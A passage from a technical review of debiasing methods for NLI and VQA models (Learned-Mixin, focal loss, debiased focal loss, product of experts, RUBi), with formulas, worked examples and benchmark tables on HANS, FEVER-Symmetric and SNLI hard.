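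Learned-Mixin works on VQA-CP because the question often shows whether the typical answer is reliable. The usual answer to questions that begin "Is this a" is "no". The model set $g(x)$ to 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?" and to 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", which "no" doesn't answer. On the reading tasks, the model largely ignored the bias-only model by keeping $g(x)$ near zero, the loophole described earlier. Its average $g(x)$ on Adversarial SQuAD was 0.13, and the entropy penalty raised that to 5.16.

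The gains with the penalty are the largest in the table, but the score of 51.84 on Adversarial SQuAD depends on knowledge of the test set. The bias-only model ignores pronouns and numbers because the added sentences never repeat those from the question. Without that knowledge, the score is 48.30. In-distribution F1 also fell, from 80.61 to 75.94.

The more serious reservation is that Clark and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on the test sets, because no development set had a similar shift. They acknowledged this as an important caveat. The chosen values run from 0.005 for two of the artificial cues to 2.0 for Adversarial SQuAD, a 400-fold range, so someone with a new dataset and no shifted test data would have little idea which value to try first. The other objectives have no such setting, so their scores are better estimates of what a new user would get.

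Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, criticised this practice across the research on VQA-CP and listed Learned-Mixin among the methods affected. They pointed out that the answers to each question type have nearly opposite distributions in training and test, so a method can score well by avoiding answers that were common in training. To demonstrate this, they drew answers at random, with probabilities inverse to the training frequencies for the question type. This got 83.25% of the yes/no questions right without using the image, compared with 72.58% for Learned-Mixin +H.

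In their breakdown by question type, Learned-Mixin gained about 30 points over their own baseline on yes/no questions but under 2 on open questions, whose answers are much harder to guess. Adding the entropy penalty raised accuracy on number questions from 14.61% to 31.12%, left yes/no accuracy unchanged and added 1.4 points on open questions. On VQA v2, the original dataset with a random split, the penalty lowered Learned-Mixin's accuracy from 63.26% to 56.35% when the model was both trained and tested there. Most of the 13-point improvement on VQA-CP therefore comes from questions on which a model can gain by inverting its training statistics, and only the 3-point gain on open questions is reasonable evidence of better use of the image.

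## Debiased focal loss: how it works and what it achieved, 2020

Reweight is simpler than PoE but did about as well on HANS. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues generalised Reweight by adding an exponent that controls how strongly the loss discounts biased examples. They took the exponent from focal loss, a loss function for finding objects in photographs, and called the result debiased focal loss (DFL). They compared DFL with PoE on fact verification and natural language inference. They trained the bias-only model and the main model together instead of one after the other.

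### Focal loss in object detection

A one-stage object detector checks between 10,000 and 100,000 candidate locations in each image, and only a few contain an object. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) identified this imbalance as the main reason such detectors were less accurate than two-stage ones, which first narrow the candidates to one or two thousand. Most background locations are easy to classify, but cross-entropy still gives each one a small loss, and together these losses dominate training.

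Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct label $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FL} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

The focusing parameter $\gamma$ is zero or larger, and setting it to zero gives ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma = 2$. At that value, the loss is multiplied by 0.01 for an example with $p_y = 0.9$ and by at least 0.25 for one with $p_y$ of 0.5 or less.

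Suppose an image has 1,000 background locations with $p_y = 0.9$ and one object with $p_y = 0.1$. Under cross-entropy, the background losses add up to 105 and the object's loss is 2.3. Under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, the background total is 1.05 and the object's loss is 1.87, so the object contributes more to the total loss than the background does.

Focal loss increases the relative influence of examples with large errors, whereas robust loss functions, such as the Huber loss, reduce it because those examples may be outliers. This makes focal loss risky if the data contain labelling mistakes. DFL has a similar weakness. If an example contradicts the shortcut because an annotator chose the wrong label, DFL gives it the same high weight as a genuine exception.

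### Focal loss without a bias-only model

A shortcut creates a similar imbalance, with many examples that follow it and few exceptions. If the main model learns the shortcut early, the examples that follow it become easy, and focal loss discounts them without a second model. Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, as a kind of ablation of DFL (a test of the method with one component removed). They trained BERT on MNLI five times for each of six values of $\gamma$ and kept the version with the lowest validation loss from each run. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of those values.

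| $\gamma$ | MNLI | MNLI hard | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 83.82 | 76.08 | 99.6 | 4.8 | 52.20 |
| 2 | 83.38 | 75.32 | 98.6 | 11.2 | 54.91 |
| 5 | 82.65 | 74.35 | 92.0 | 27.1 | 59.54 |
| 10 | 81.84 | 73.50 | 19.8 | 92.7 | 56.22 |

Accuracy on HANS improved by 7 points at $\gamma = 5$, but accuracy on the hard subset of MNLI fell with each increase in $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 10$, the model had largely switched its default answer from entailment to non-entailment. The gain at $\gamma = 5$ also depends on when training stops. When Rajič and colleagues trained for longer, the model trained with cross-entropy reached 64.76% on HANS and the best focal loss model reached 65.22%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

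Focal loss treats all easy examples alike, whether the model solved them with a shortcut or by comparing the two sentences. It also discounts exceptions to the shortcut as soon as the model starts to get them right. At $\gamma = 5$, an example with $p_y = 0.5$ keeps only 3% of its loss, so training does little to raise that probability further. This hurt performance when Rajič and colleagues added 1,000 HANS training examples to MNLI. BERT scored 94.23% on HANS with cross-entropy, but only 67.56% with focal loss at $\gamma = 5$.

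### Taking the discount from the bias-only model

DFL keeps the form of focal loss but calculates the discount from the bias-only model's probability for the correct label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DFL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-b_{i,y_i})^{\gamma}\log p_{i,y_i}$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is cross-entropy, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is Reweight. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$ by default and did not tune it. The weight no longer depends on the main model's progress, so a counter-bias example keeps its influence until the main model fits it well. The table shows the weight of an example for three values of $b_y$, the bias-only model's probability for the correct label.

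| $b_y$ | $\gamma = 1$ (Reweight) | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (biased example) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.33 (no information, three labels) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 (counter-bias example) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The ratios between these weights matter more than their absolute values, since multiplying every weight by the same number has much the same effect as changing the learning rate. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 hardly changes the weight of the counter-bias example but cuts the weight of the biased one from a tenth to a hundredth. The counter-bias example then counts 90 times as much as the biased one, compared with 9.5 times under Reweight.

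A larger $\gamma$ does little to fix Reweight's difficulty with cues that only rule out one label. On Clark and colleagues' Excluder cue, the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on 97% of the examples. With $\gamma = 2$, the remaining 3% would make up about 10% of the total weight, but they would need to make up a third for the cue to become uninformative.

### Training both models together

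Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained the two models at the same time, which they considered more convenient than the two-stage training of 2019. The bias-only model minimises ordinary cross-entropy on its own predictions. The main model minimises the DFL or PoE loss, which updates only the main model's parameters.

If the DFL loss also updated the bias-only model, training could reduce the loss by raising $b_y$, since that shrinks the example's weight. The derivative with respect to $b_y$ is $\gamma(1-b_y)^{\gamma-1}\log p_y$, which is largest in magnitude on the examples the main model predicts worst. The bias-only model would then learn to down-weight difficult examples, whether or not a shortcut solves them.

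The bias-only loss must also not update any parameters that the two models share. A hypothesis-only classifier can be a few small layers on top of the main model's sentence encoder, the part that turns text into vectors. If the classifier's loss updated the encoder, the encoder would learn to represent hypotheses in the way that best reveals the label. The main model uses the same vectors, so this would strengthen the shortcut that the method is meant to weaken. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore blocked the classifier's gradient from reaching the encoder.

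A disadvantage of joint training is that the main model can learn some of the shortcut early on. An untrained bias-only model gives every label roughly the same probability, so at the start PoE is close to cross-entropy and DFL gives all examples similar weights. This phase is probably short, because the bias-only models are small and have simple patterns to learn, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did not train the same models in two stages for comparison.

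### RUBi, the baseline

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used RUBi, another method with joint training, as a baseline. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, designed it for visual question answering, where a model may answer "yellow" to any question about the color of a banana. During training, a branch that sees only the question computes a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. RUBi multiplies the main model's scores by this mask before the softmax:

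$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(s \odot \sigma(t)\big)$$

Here $s$ contains the main model's scores, $t$ contains the question branch's scores, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists answer by answer. In Cadene and colleagues' example, the mask lowers the loss on a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises it on a green one from 0.69 to 1.20. As in DFL, the branch has its own loss, which does not update the shared question encoder, but unlike in DFL, the main loss also updates the branch.

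On VQA-CP, RUBi raised accuracy from 38.46% to 47.11%. Accuracy rose from 42.85% to 68.65% on yes/no questions and from 12.81% to 20.28% on number questions, but stayed at 43.2% on all other questions. Teney and colleagues warned about this pattern.

RUBi's formula also has a flaw that PoE's lacks. Adding the same number to all of a model's scores leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the mask's effect. For example, suppose the mask is 0.9 for contradiction and 0.1 for each of the other two labels. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give contradiction a probability of 58%, and the mask raises this to 73%. Scores of −1, −2 and −2 also give contradiction 58%, but the mask lowers it to 20%, because it changes contradiction's score to −0.9 and the other two to −0.2. Whether a biased example's loss goes up or down therefore depends partly on the overall level of the scores.

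### One hypothesis with two premises

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues illustrate their methods with the hypothesis "The woman is not sleeping". Because of the "not", their bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and each of the other two labels 0.05. Suppose the main model, early in training, gives contradiction 0.50 and the others 0.25 each, whatever the premise.

If the premise is "The woman is asleep", the correct label is contradiction and the shortcut works. If the premise is "The woman is awake", the correct label is entailment, so the pair is a counter-bias example. The table shows the size of the gradient on the correct label's score, which measures how strongly the example raises that score in training.

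| Objective | Contradiction correct | Entailment correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.30 | 0.81 | 2.7 |
| Reweight | 0.05 | 0.71 | 14 |
| DFL, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.005 | 0.68 | 135 |
| PoE | 0.053 | 0.97 | 18.5 |

For cross-entropy, the size of the gradient is $1 - p_y$. Reweight multiplies this by $1 - b_y$, and DFL multiplies it by $(1-b_y)^2$. PoE multiplies the two models' probabilities, which gives 0.45 for contradiction and 0.0125 for each of the other two labels. Dividing by the sum, 0.475, gives a $\hat p$ of 0.947 for contradiction and 0.026 for each of the others, and the size of the gradient is $1 - \hat p_y$.

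DFL discounts the biased example ten times as heavily as PoE does. On the counter-bias example, PoE produces a larger gradient than cross-entropy (0.97 compared with 0.75). DFL's gradient can never exceed cross-entropy's because its weight is at most 1, so it can only make a counter-bias example more important relative to the others.

PoE also changes the direction of the update. When entailment is the correct label, cross-entropy lowers the contradiction score by 0.50 and the neutral score by 0.25. DFL lowers them in the same proportion, by 0.45 and 0.23. PoE lowers them by 0.95 and 0.03, so it applies nearly all of the correction to the label that the shortcut favours.

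When the bias-only model gives every label one third, PoE leaves the gradient unchanged, but DFL multiplies it by $(2/3)^2 = 0.44$.

### How the discount can reverse a shortcut

A discount this strong can overcorrect for a shortcut. If the bias-only model is accurate, then among the examples with a given cue, label $k$ has a share of the total weight proportional to $b_k(1-b_k)^{\gamma}$. The expression for Reweight is the same but without the exponent. A main model that saw only the cue would minimise its loss by predicting these shares. The table shows the share of the label that the cue favours when there are three labels and the other two are equally common.

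| Favoured label's true share | $\gamma = 1$ (Reweight) | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 31% | 23% |
| 83% ("did not" in FEVER) | 48% | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 49% | 9% | 1% |

The cue is uninformative when this share is one third. With $\gamma = 2$, DFL nearly removes a weak cue but turns a strong one into evidence against the label it used to favour. A $\gamma$ of about 1.35 would balance the labels for "did not", but no single value balances cues of different strengths. PoE needs no such setting, since it balances cues of any strength if the bias-only model is accurate.

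A main model that can infer the label from both texts gains little from using the cue in either direction, so the reversal should matter most for weaker models. Its effect should also vary by challenge set, because learning the reverse of the shortcut helps a model on a hard set but not on FEVER-Symmetric, where every claim appears with both labels.

The balance between labels does not change at all if the weight ignores the correct label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, a single-author preprint from 2026, calls its objective PoE but does not multiply the two models' probabilities. It weights each example's cross-entropy by

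$$w_i = \frac{1}{(\max_k b_{i,k})^{\lambda} + \epsilon}, \qquad \lambda = 1.5$$

where $\epsilon$ is a constant, and then divides by the average weight. The weight depends on how confident the bias-only model is and not on whether it is right, so "The woman is not sleeping" gets the same weight with either premise. If 90% of the examples with a certain cue are contradictions, contradictions still have 90% of the weight afterwards. The method reduces the influence of the biased examples, but it reduces that of the counter-bias examples just as much.

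For this reason, the preprint's small drop in agreement with its hypothesis-only model is not evidence about PoE, and there are other reasons for caution. The preprint reports a weight of 2.74 at a confidence of 0.38 and 0.27 at a confidence of 0.91, a tenfold difference, but the formula gives a factor of 3.7. It puts the hypothesis-only model's accuracy at 57.7% in some places and 45.80% in another. A caption describes its comparison of $\lambda$ values as "simulated", and it measures robustness with the author's own tests instead of HANS or SNLI hard.

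### Results on the challenge sets

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested each objective against one shortcut at a time. The bias-only model received only the claim for FEVER, only the hypothesis for the SNLI and MNLI hard sets, and word-overlap features for HANS. The main models were BERT, from 2018, and InferSent, a recurrent network from 2017 that encodes the two sentences separately before comparing them. Each cell of the table gives percent accuracy first on ordinary test or development data, then on the challenge set.

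| Challenge set and main model | Cross-entropy | RUBi | DFL, $\gamma = 2$ | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER-Symmetric, BERT | 85.99 / 56.49 | 86.23 / 57.60 | 83.07 / 64.02 | 86.46 / 66.25 |
| SNLI hard, BERT | 90.53 / 80.53 | 90.69 / 80.62 | 89.57 / 83.01 | 90.11 / 82.15 |
| SNLI hard, InferSent | 84.24 / 68.91 | 83.93 / 69.64 | 73.54 / 73.05 | 80.35 / 73.69 |
| MNLI mismatched hard, BERT | 84.53 / 77.55 | 85.17 / 78.63 | 84.85 / 78.92 | 84.85 / 79.23 |
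| MNLI mismatched hard, InferSent | 69.99 / 56.53 | 70.53 / 58.08 | 61.12 / 59.05 | 65.85 / 59.14 |
| HANS, BERT | 84.51 / 61.88 | 84.53 / 61.76 | 83.95 / 69.26 | 84.19 / 66.31 |

DFL and PoE improved on cross-entropy in every comparison. The largest gains were on FEVER-Symmetric, where PoE added 9.8 points and DFL 7.5. Both did better there than Schuster and colleagues' phrase weights, which had reached 61.6%. BERT gained only 1.4 to 2.5 points on the hard sets, where it had less room to improve because it already scored about 80% with ordinary training. RUBi never gained more than 1.5 points on a challenge set and had no effect on HANS.

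Access to MNLI's official scoring system is limited, so Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues submitted only their best BERT models. PoE improved accuracy on the official mismatched hard set from 75.75% to 76.83%. This 1.1-point gain is smaller than the 1.7-point gain on the development data, but it was measured on examples they had not used to choose the models.

Neither DFL nor PoE is clearly better in the table. With BERT, DFL scores higher on SNLI hard and HANS, and PoE scores higher on FEVER-Symmetric and MNLI hard. FEVER-Symmetric has only 956 pairs, so a score near 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and PoE's 2.2-point lead could be chance. DFL's 0.9-point lead on SNLI hard is similarly uncertain. A learned reversal would help DFL on SNLI hard and not on FEVER-Symmetric, which fits the BERT results, but with InferSent, PoE scored slightly higher than DFL on SNLI hard.

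Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also checked whether their models had become less similar to the bias-only model. They measured the correlation between the two models' losses across test examples, which is high when both models tend to have high losses on the same examples. DFL and PoE both lowered the correlation. PoE lowered it more on MNLI, where it also scored higher on the hard set, and DFL lowered it more on HANS, where it also had higher accuracy. This supports the explanation that the gains come from weaker reliance on the shortcut, though it compares only a few models and is not a causal test.

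Adversarial methods instead try to remove the shortcut from the sentence encoder by training it so that a hypothesis-only classifier fails. With InferSent on SNLI hard, two versions scored 66.27% and 55.60%, both below cross-entropy training. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues argued that the features a hypothesis-only model uses may include information that the full task needs, so removing them can hurt the main model. DFL and PoE change only the training signal and leave that information available.

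### The cost on ordinary examples

Debiasing lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy only slightly. The largest drop was 2.9 points, with DFL on FEVER, and PoE never lowered accuracy by more than half a point. DFL lowered InferSent's accuracy on the SNLI test set by 10.7 points, from 84.24% to 73.54%, and raised its accuracy on the hard subset by 4.1 points.

The published figures allow an estimate of where this loss occurred. SNLI hard contains the test examples that a fastText classifier got wrong. The classifier was right on 67% of the test set, so about a third of the examples are hard. Accuracy on the remaining, easy examples can be estimated from accuracy on the full test set and on SNLI hard.

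| Main model and objective | SNLI hard | SNLI easy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent, cross-entropy | 68.9 | 91.8 |
| InferSent, DFL | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| InferSent, PoE | 73.7 | 83.6 |
| BERT, cross-entropy | 80.5 | 95.5 |
| BERT, DFL | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| BERT, PoE | 82.2 | 94.0 |

With DFL, InferSent was about equally accurate on easy and hard examples, as one might expect of a model that ignores the hypothesis cues. But PoE reached slightly higher accuracy on the hard examples while scoring 10 points more on the easy ones, so most of the accuracy InferSent lost with DFL was unnecessary for the improvement on hard examples. The pattern was similar on MNLI, where DFL lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.9 points and PoE by 4.1, with almost identical gains on the hard set.

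The size of the discount is a likely cause. At $\gamma = 2$, a hundred examples with $b_y = 0.9$ provide as much training signal as one undiscounted example. InferSent lacks BERT's pretraining, so it has to learn how to compare sentences from these examples. A weaker model is also more likely to rely on a reversed cue, which would lower its accuracy on easy examples in particular.

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from undertraining. Rajič and colleagues, who took their InferSent settings from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, list stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate that shrinks after every epoch. With this optimizer, DFL's smaller gradients produce smaller steps, so the model has made less progress by the time the learning rate becomes negligible. A higher starting rate might have recovered some of the accuracy.

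### Choosing gamma

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues varied $\gamma$ with InferSent on SNLI. As $\gamma$ increased, ordinary accuracy fell, while accuracy on the hard set improved over a wide range of values. The best trade-off between the two depends on how often the shortcut will fail in the data the model is eventually used on. Held-out data from the training distribution can't be used to estimate this, and choosing $\gamma$ by accuracy on such data alone would usually favor the smallest value.

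On HANS, they also tried $\gamma$ values of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The best was $\gamma = 3$, with 71.95% on HANS and 82.76% on MNLI, compared with 69.26% and 83.95% for the default. However, they selected this value on HANS itself, because there was no separate development set with the same shift and they wanted a fair comparison with Learned-Mixin +H, whose penalty Clark and colleagues had also tuned on the test data. They reported the default result as well.

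Tuning on the test set was common. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, list it among the reasons it is unclear how well debiasing methods work. The 69.26% at the default setting is therefore the better estimate.

Even that figure provides little evidence that the exponent is useful. Clark and colleagues' Reweight, which is DFL with $\gamma = 1$, had scored 69.19% on HANS. The two experiments used different bias-only models, so they don't isolate the effect of $\gamma$. Besides the overlap features, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used similarities between BERT's representations of the words in the two sentences, and whether the hypothesis is a complete subtree of the premise's parse tree. The better bias-only model may have helped DFL while the larger exponent did nothing, or the two changes may have offset each other.

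The gain on HANS also depends on how long the baseline trains. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT for three epochs and got 61.88% with cross-entropy, 7.4 points below DFL. Rajič and colleagues got 52.20% with early stopping and 64.76% without it. That gap of more than 12 points is larger than the effect of any objective in the table. Against the higher baseline, DFL's advantage would be 4.5 points.

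PoE scored higher than DFL on HANS in earlier results from the same research group. Karimi and Henderson's November 2019 slides, *Simple but Effective Techniques to Reduce Dataset Biases*, reported 61.10% for cross-entropy, 64.99% for DFL and 66.55% for PoE. In the 2020 paper, PoE's score was almost the same, but DFL's was 4.3 points higher. The FEVER and SNLI figures did not change. The 2020 HANS scores are averages over four runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 points for DFL and 0.6 for PoE, so DFL's lead is consistent within that experiment. However, the reversal since 2019 suggests that the lead depends on details of the set-up that those standard deviations do not capture.

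## Why one bias-only model corrects one bias, and why gains are uneven

Most of the results so far come from test sets that target the same shortcut the bias-only model captured. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested their models on a shortcut that the bias-only model could not capture, the gains mostly disappeared. This happens because of how each example's weight is determined.

### What a weight depends on

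DFL multiplies an example's loss by $(1-b_y)^{\gamma}$, and $b_y$ depends only on the label and on the features $x_b$ that the bias-only model receives. Two examples that share a label and the same $x_b$ always get the same weight, however different they are otherwise. Minimising the weighted loss is equivalent to ordinary training on data drawn from

$$P_w(x, y) \propto P(x, y)\,\big(1-b_y(x_b)\big)^{\gamma}$$

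If $x_r$ stands for the rest of the input, it follows that

$$P_w(x_r \mid x_b, y) = P(x_r \mid x_b, y)$$

If a second cue $u$ in $x_r$ is independent of $x_b$ given the label, re-weighting does not change its frequency within each label, so $P_w(u \mid y) = P(u \mid y)$. For example, if the bias-only model uses only word overlap, and "nobody" is unrelated to overlap within each label, "nobody" stays as common among contradictions and as rare among entailments as before.

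In this made-up example, a task has two equally common labels and 1,000 training examples. Cue A matches the label in 90% of them and cue B in 80%, independently given the label. The bias-only model takes only A as input and is calibrated, so $b_y$ is 0.9 when A matches and 0.1 when it does not.

| Examples | Number | Total weight, Reweight | Total weight, DFL with $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
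| A and B both match | 720 | 72 | 7.2 |
| Only A matches | 180 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Only B matches | 80 | 72 | 64.8 |
| Neither matches | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 180 | 90 |
| Share where A matches | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Share where B matches | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Reweight makes A uninformative, and DFL turns it into evidence for the wrong label. Neither method changes B, and PoE doesn't either. A contributes $\log 9 = 2.2$ to the log-odds, and B adds $\log 4 = 1.4$. In PoE, the bias-only model already accounts for the 2.2, so the main model learns the remaining 1.4, which is B's full strength.

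Suppose that the main model has nothing but these two cues. With cross-entropy it follows A whenever they disagree, because 2.2 is more than 1.4. With Reweight or PoE it follows B. With DFL it predicts the opposite of A. Its accuracy then depends almost entirely on the test set:

| Test set | Cross-entropy | Reweight or PoE | DFL, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 90% | 80% | 10% |
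| A is random | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| A always fails | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| B always fails | 90% | 0% | 10% |

A real main model also compares the two texts, so the differences between real test sets are much smaller. But the last row shows that correcting for one shortcut can lower accuracy on examples where another fails, because A gave the right answer on many of them.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives a general rule for this in a linear model. Its method edits the training inputs to make a shortcut random, which affects A the same way Reweight does in the illustration. If the illustration also includes a genuine feature that is right 75% of the time, that feature is worth 1.1. When A is right and B is wrong, the evidence for the correct label is $1.1 + 2.2 - 1.4 = 1.9$, and the model answers correctly. Without A, the evidence is $1.1 - 1.4 = -0.3$, and the model gets the same example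 wrong. However, accuracy on the worst group of examples never falls as the edits cover more shortcuts.

Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Treating both raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%. Re-weighting had a similar side effect on UrbanCars, a set of car images with two shortcuts. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples an initial model got wrong, closed the accuracy gap due to the background but widened the gap due to a second object in the picture to 16.4 points.

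### Shortcuts that occur together

Real shortcuts are rarely independent, so correcting for A can also lower or raise B's match rate, even though the bias-only model never saw B. With A still matching on 90% of 1,000 examples and B on 80%, Reweight lowers B's match rate to 62% if B matches on 760 of the 900 examples where A matches and on 40 of the other 100. B's match rate rises to 89% if B instead matches on 700 of the 900 and on all of the other 100.

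In MNLI, a shortcut based on negation predicts the correct label for about half of the training pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, so giving these pairs more weight may also strengthen that shortcut.

### Testing on the other shortcut

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with a bias-only model for hypothesis cues, with one for word overlap, and with both. They tested each version on the mismatched hard set and HANS. The figures are accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over runs where the paper reports them.

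| Bias-only model | Objective | MNLI mismatched | MNLI hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | 84.53 | 77.55 | 61.88 ± 1.9 |
| Hypothesis | PoE | 84.85 | 79.23 | 60.43 |
| Hypothesis | DFL | 84.85 | 78.92 | 60.63 |
| Overlap | PoE | 84.55 | 77.90 ± 0.3 | 66.31 ± 0.6 |
| Overlap | DFL | 84.30 | 77.66 ± 0.6 | 69.26 ± 0.2 |
| Both | Joint PoE | 84.39 | 78.61 ± 0.1 | 68.04 ± 1.2 |
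| Both | Joint DFL | 84.49 | 78.36 ± 0.4 | 69.10 ± 0.7 |

Training against hypothesis cues raised hard-set scores by 1.7 points (PoE) and 1.4 points (DFL) but did not improve HANS scores. Those were 1.5 and 1.2 points below cross-entropy, which is within one standard deviation of the baseline, so the drops don't establish harm. Training against overlap raised HANS scores by 4.4 and 7.4 points but hard-set scores by only 0.4 and 0.1.

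He and colleagues, by contrast, had found that debiasing with a hypothesis-only model greatly improved BERT on the lexical overlap part of HANS. Their bias-only model was a full BERT classifier trained beforehand, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a shallow classifier trained alongside the main model. A stronger hypothesis-only model may pick up cues that correlate with overlap, although BERT's scores on that part of HANS also vary widely by chance.

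An independent comparison mostly supports the narrower effect. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT on MNLI with Reweight and PoE against three shortcuts. Their bias-only models were Clark and colleagues' overlap model, RoBERTa trained on the hypothesis alone, and a classifier built from the lengths of the two sentences. The table gives medians of three runs. The last column averages scores on four NLI datasets that do not target a particular shortcut.

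| Bias-only model | Objective | SNLI hard | HANS | General NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | 72.2 | 63.8 | 58.0 |
| Overlap | Reweight | 70.9 | 69.2 | 56.8 |
| Overlap | PoE | 71.4 | 71.0 | 56.6 |
| Hypothesis | Reweight | 72.6 | 65.7 | 57.5 |
| Hypothesis | PoE | 71.8 | 63.8 | 56.7 |
| Length | Reweight | 72.6 | 56.9 | 57.9 |
| Length | PoE | 72.3 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| All three | Product of weights | 71.9 | 54.6 | 57.1 |
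| All three | Joint PoE | 71.3 | 61.5 | 55.9 |

The overlap model again improved accuracy on HANS but lowered it by about a point on the SNLI hard set. The hypothesis model did little for HANS or for SNLI hard, its own target. Liu and colleagues trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI here, so the cues their hypothesis model learned may not match the ones that define the hard set. More worryingly, treating length with Reweight lowered accuracy on HANS by 6.9 points. That drop is hard to attribute to chance alone, so treating length may have strengthened the reliance on overlap.

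### Modelling several shortcuts at once

The joint versions in the two tables extend the objectives to $K$ bias-only models. Joint PoE multiplies all of their probabilities with those of the main model:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\log p + \sum_{j=1}^{K}\log b^{(j)}\Big)$$

Joint DFL averages the bias-only models' probabilities and uses the average $\bar b$ in place of $b$ in the usual discount:

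$$\bar b = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} b^{(j)}$$

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose not to train a single classifier on all the biased features because they did not want it to learn relations between the features.

In the illustration, a second bias-only model that sees B would let joint PoE remove both cues completely. With averaging, an example where only A matches the label has an average probability of $(0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55$, so with $\gamma = 2$ it keeps 20% of its loss instead of 1%. The match rates are then 58% for A and 44% for B, so neither cue is exactly balanced, but averaging avoids the severe reversal that DFL causes with A alone.

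The experiment with two real shortcuts also worked. Joint PoE gained 6.2 points on HANS and 1.1 on the hard set, and joint DFL gained 7.2 and 0.8. The hard-set gains are somewhat smaller than those with the hypothesis model alone, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had expected because the main model has to satisfy both demands. So the objectives can correct more than one bias, provided that someone has identified each bias and built a model of it. This condition is hard to meet. *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) argues that almost every dataset contains countless such biases, many of them unknown and hard to separate.

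Liu and colleagues had less success when they corrected for three shortcuts at once. Joint PoE scored 61.5% on HANS and Reweight, using the product of the three weights, scored 54.6%, both below the 63.8% of ordinary training. The correction for length may be the cause, since correcting for length alone had already lowered the HANS score. Combining bias-only models can also cause problems.

One problem with joint PoE is that it can count the same cue twice. For example, a hypothesis-only model has access to the hypothesis's length, which also affects what share of its words occur in the premise. If two bias-only models both capture cue A, joint PoE counts A's 2.2 twice, and the main model learns $2.2 - 4.4 = -2.2$, the reverse of the shortcut.

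Multiplying weights also concentrates training on very few examples. In the illustration, multiplying the two Reweight weights balances both cues perfectly, but the total weight falls from 1,000 to 58, and a quarter of that comes from the 20 examples where both cues fail. In a real dataset, some of those examples would be labelling mistakes.

The most reliable combination that Liu and colleagues tried was an ensemble of three Reweight models, trained separately, one for each shortcut. It scored 72.5% on HANS, 72.6% on SNLI hard and 58.1 on the general datasets. But it needs three models at test time, and ensembles often improve accuracy even without debiasing, so comparing it with a single BERT overstates the benefit of debiasing.

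Changing the training data can also address several shortcuts. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports that training on generated, debiased versions of MNLI improved every category of Liu and colleagues' tests. In Alavi's NLI experiment, training on all twelve kinds of rewritten sentence raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%, while the best method for selecting among them reached 62.8%.

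### Gains and losses within HANS

Even when the bias-only model is well chosen, gains differ between test sets for three reasons. The modelled shortcut may not match the one the test set is designed to test. A model can score higher on some test sets by over-correcting. Accuracy also varies by chance from one training run to the next. HANS helps distinguish over-correction from real improvement because the overlap heuristics are correct on half of its examples.

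Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report accuracy for each heuristic. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on entailment examples, where the heuristic is right, and then on non-entailment examples, where it is wrong. The last row averages the three rows above it.

| Part of HANS | Cross-entropy | DFL, $\gamma = 2$ | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 96.4 / 48.9 | 84.8 / 71.1 | 92.2 / 59.2 |
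| Subsequence | 99.7 / 7.2 | 94.3 / 24.3 | 98.6 / 14.6 |
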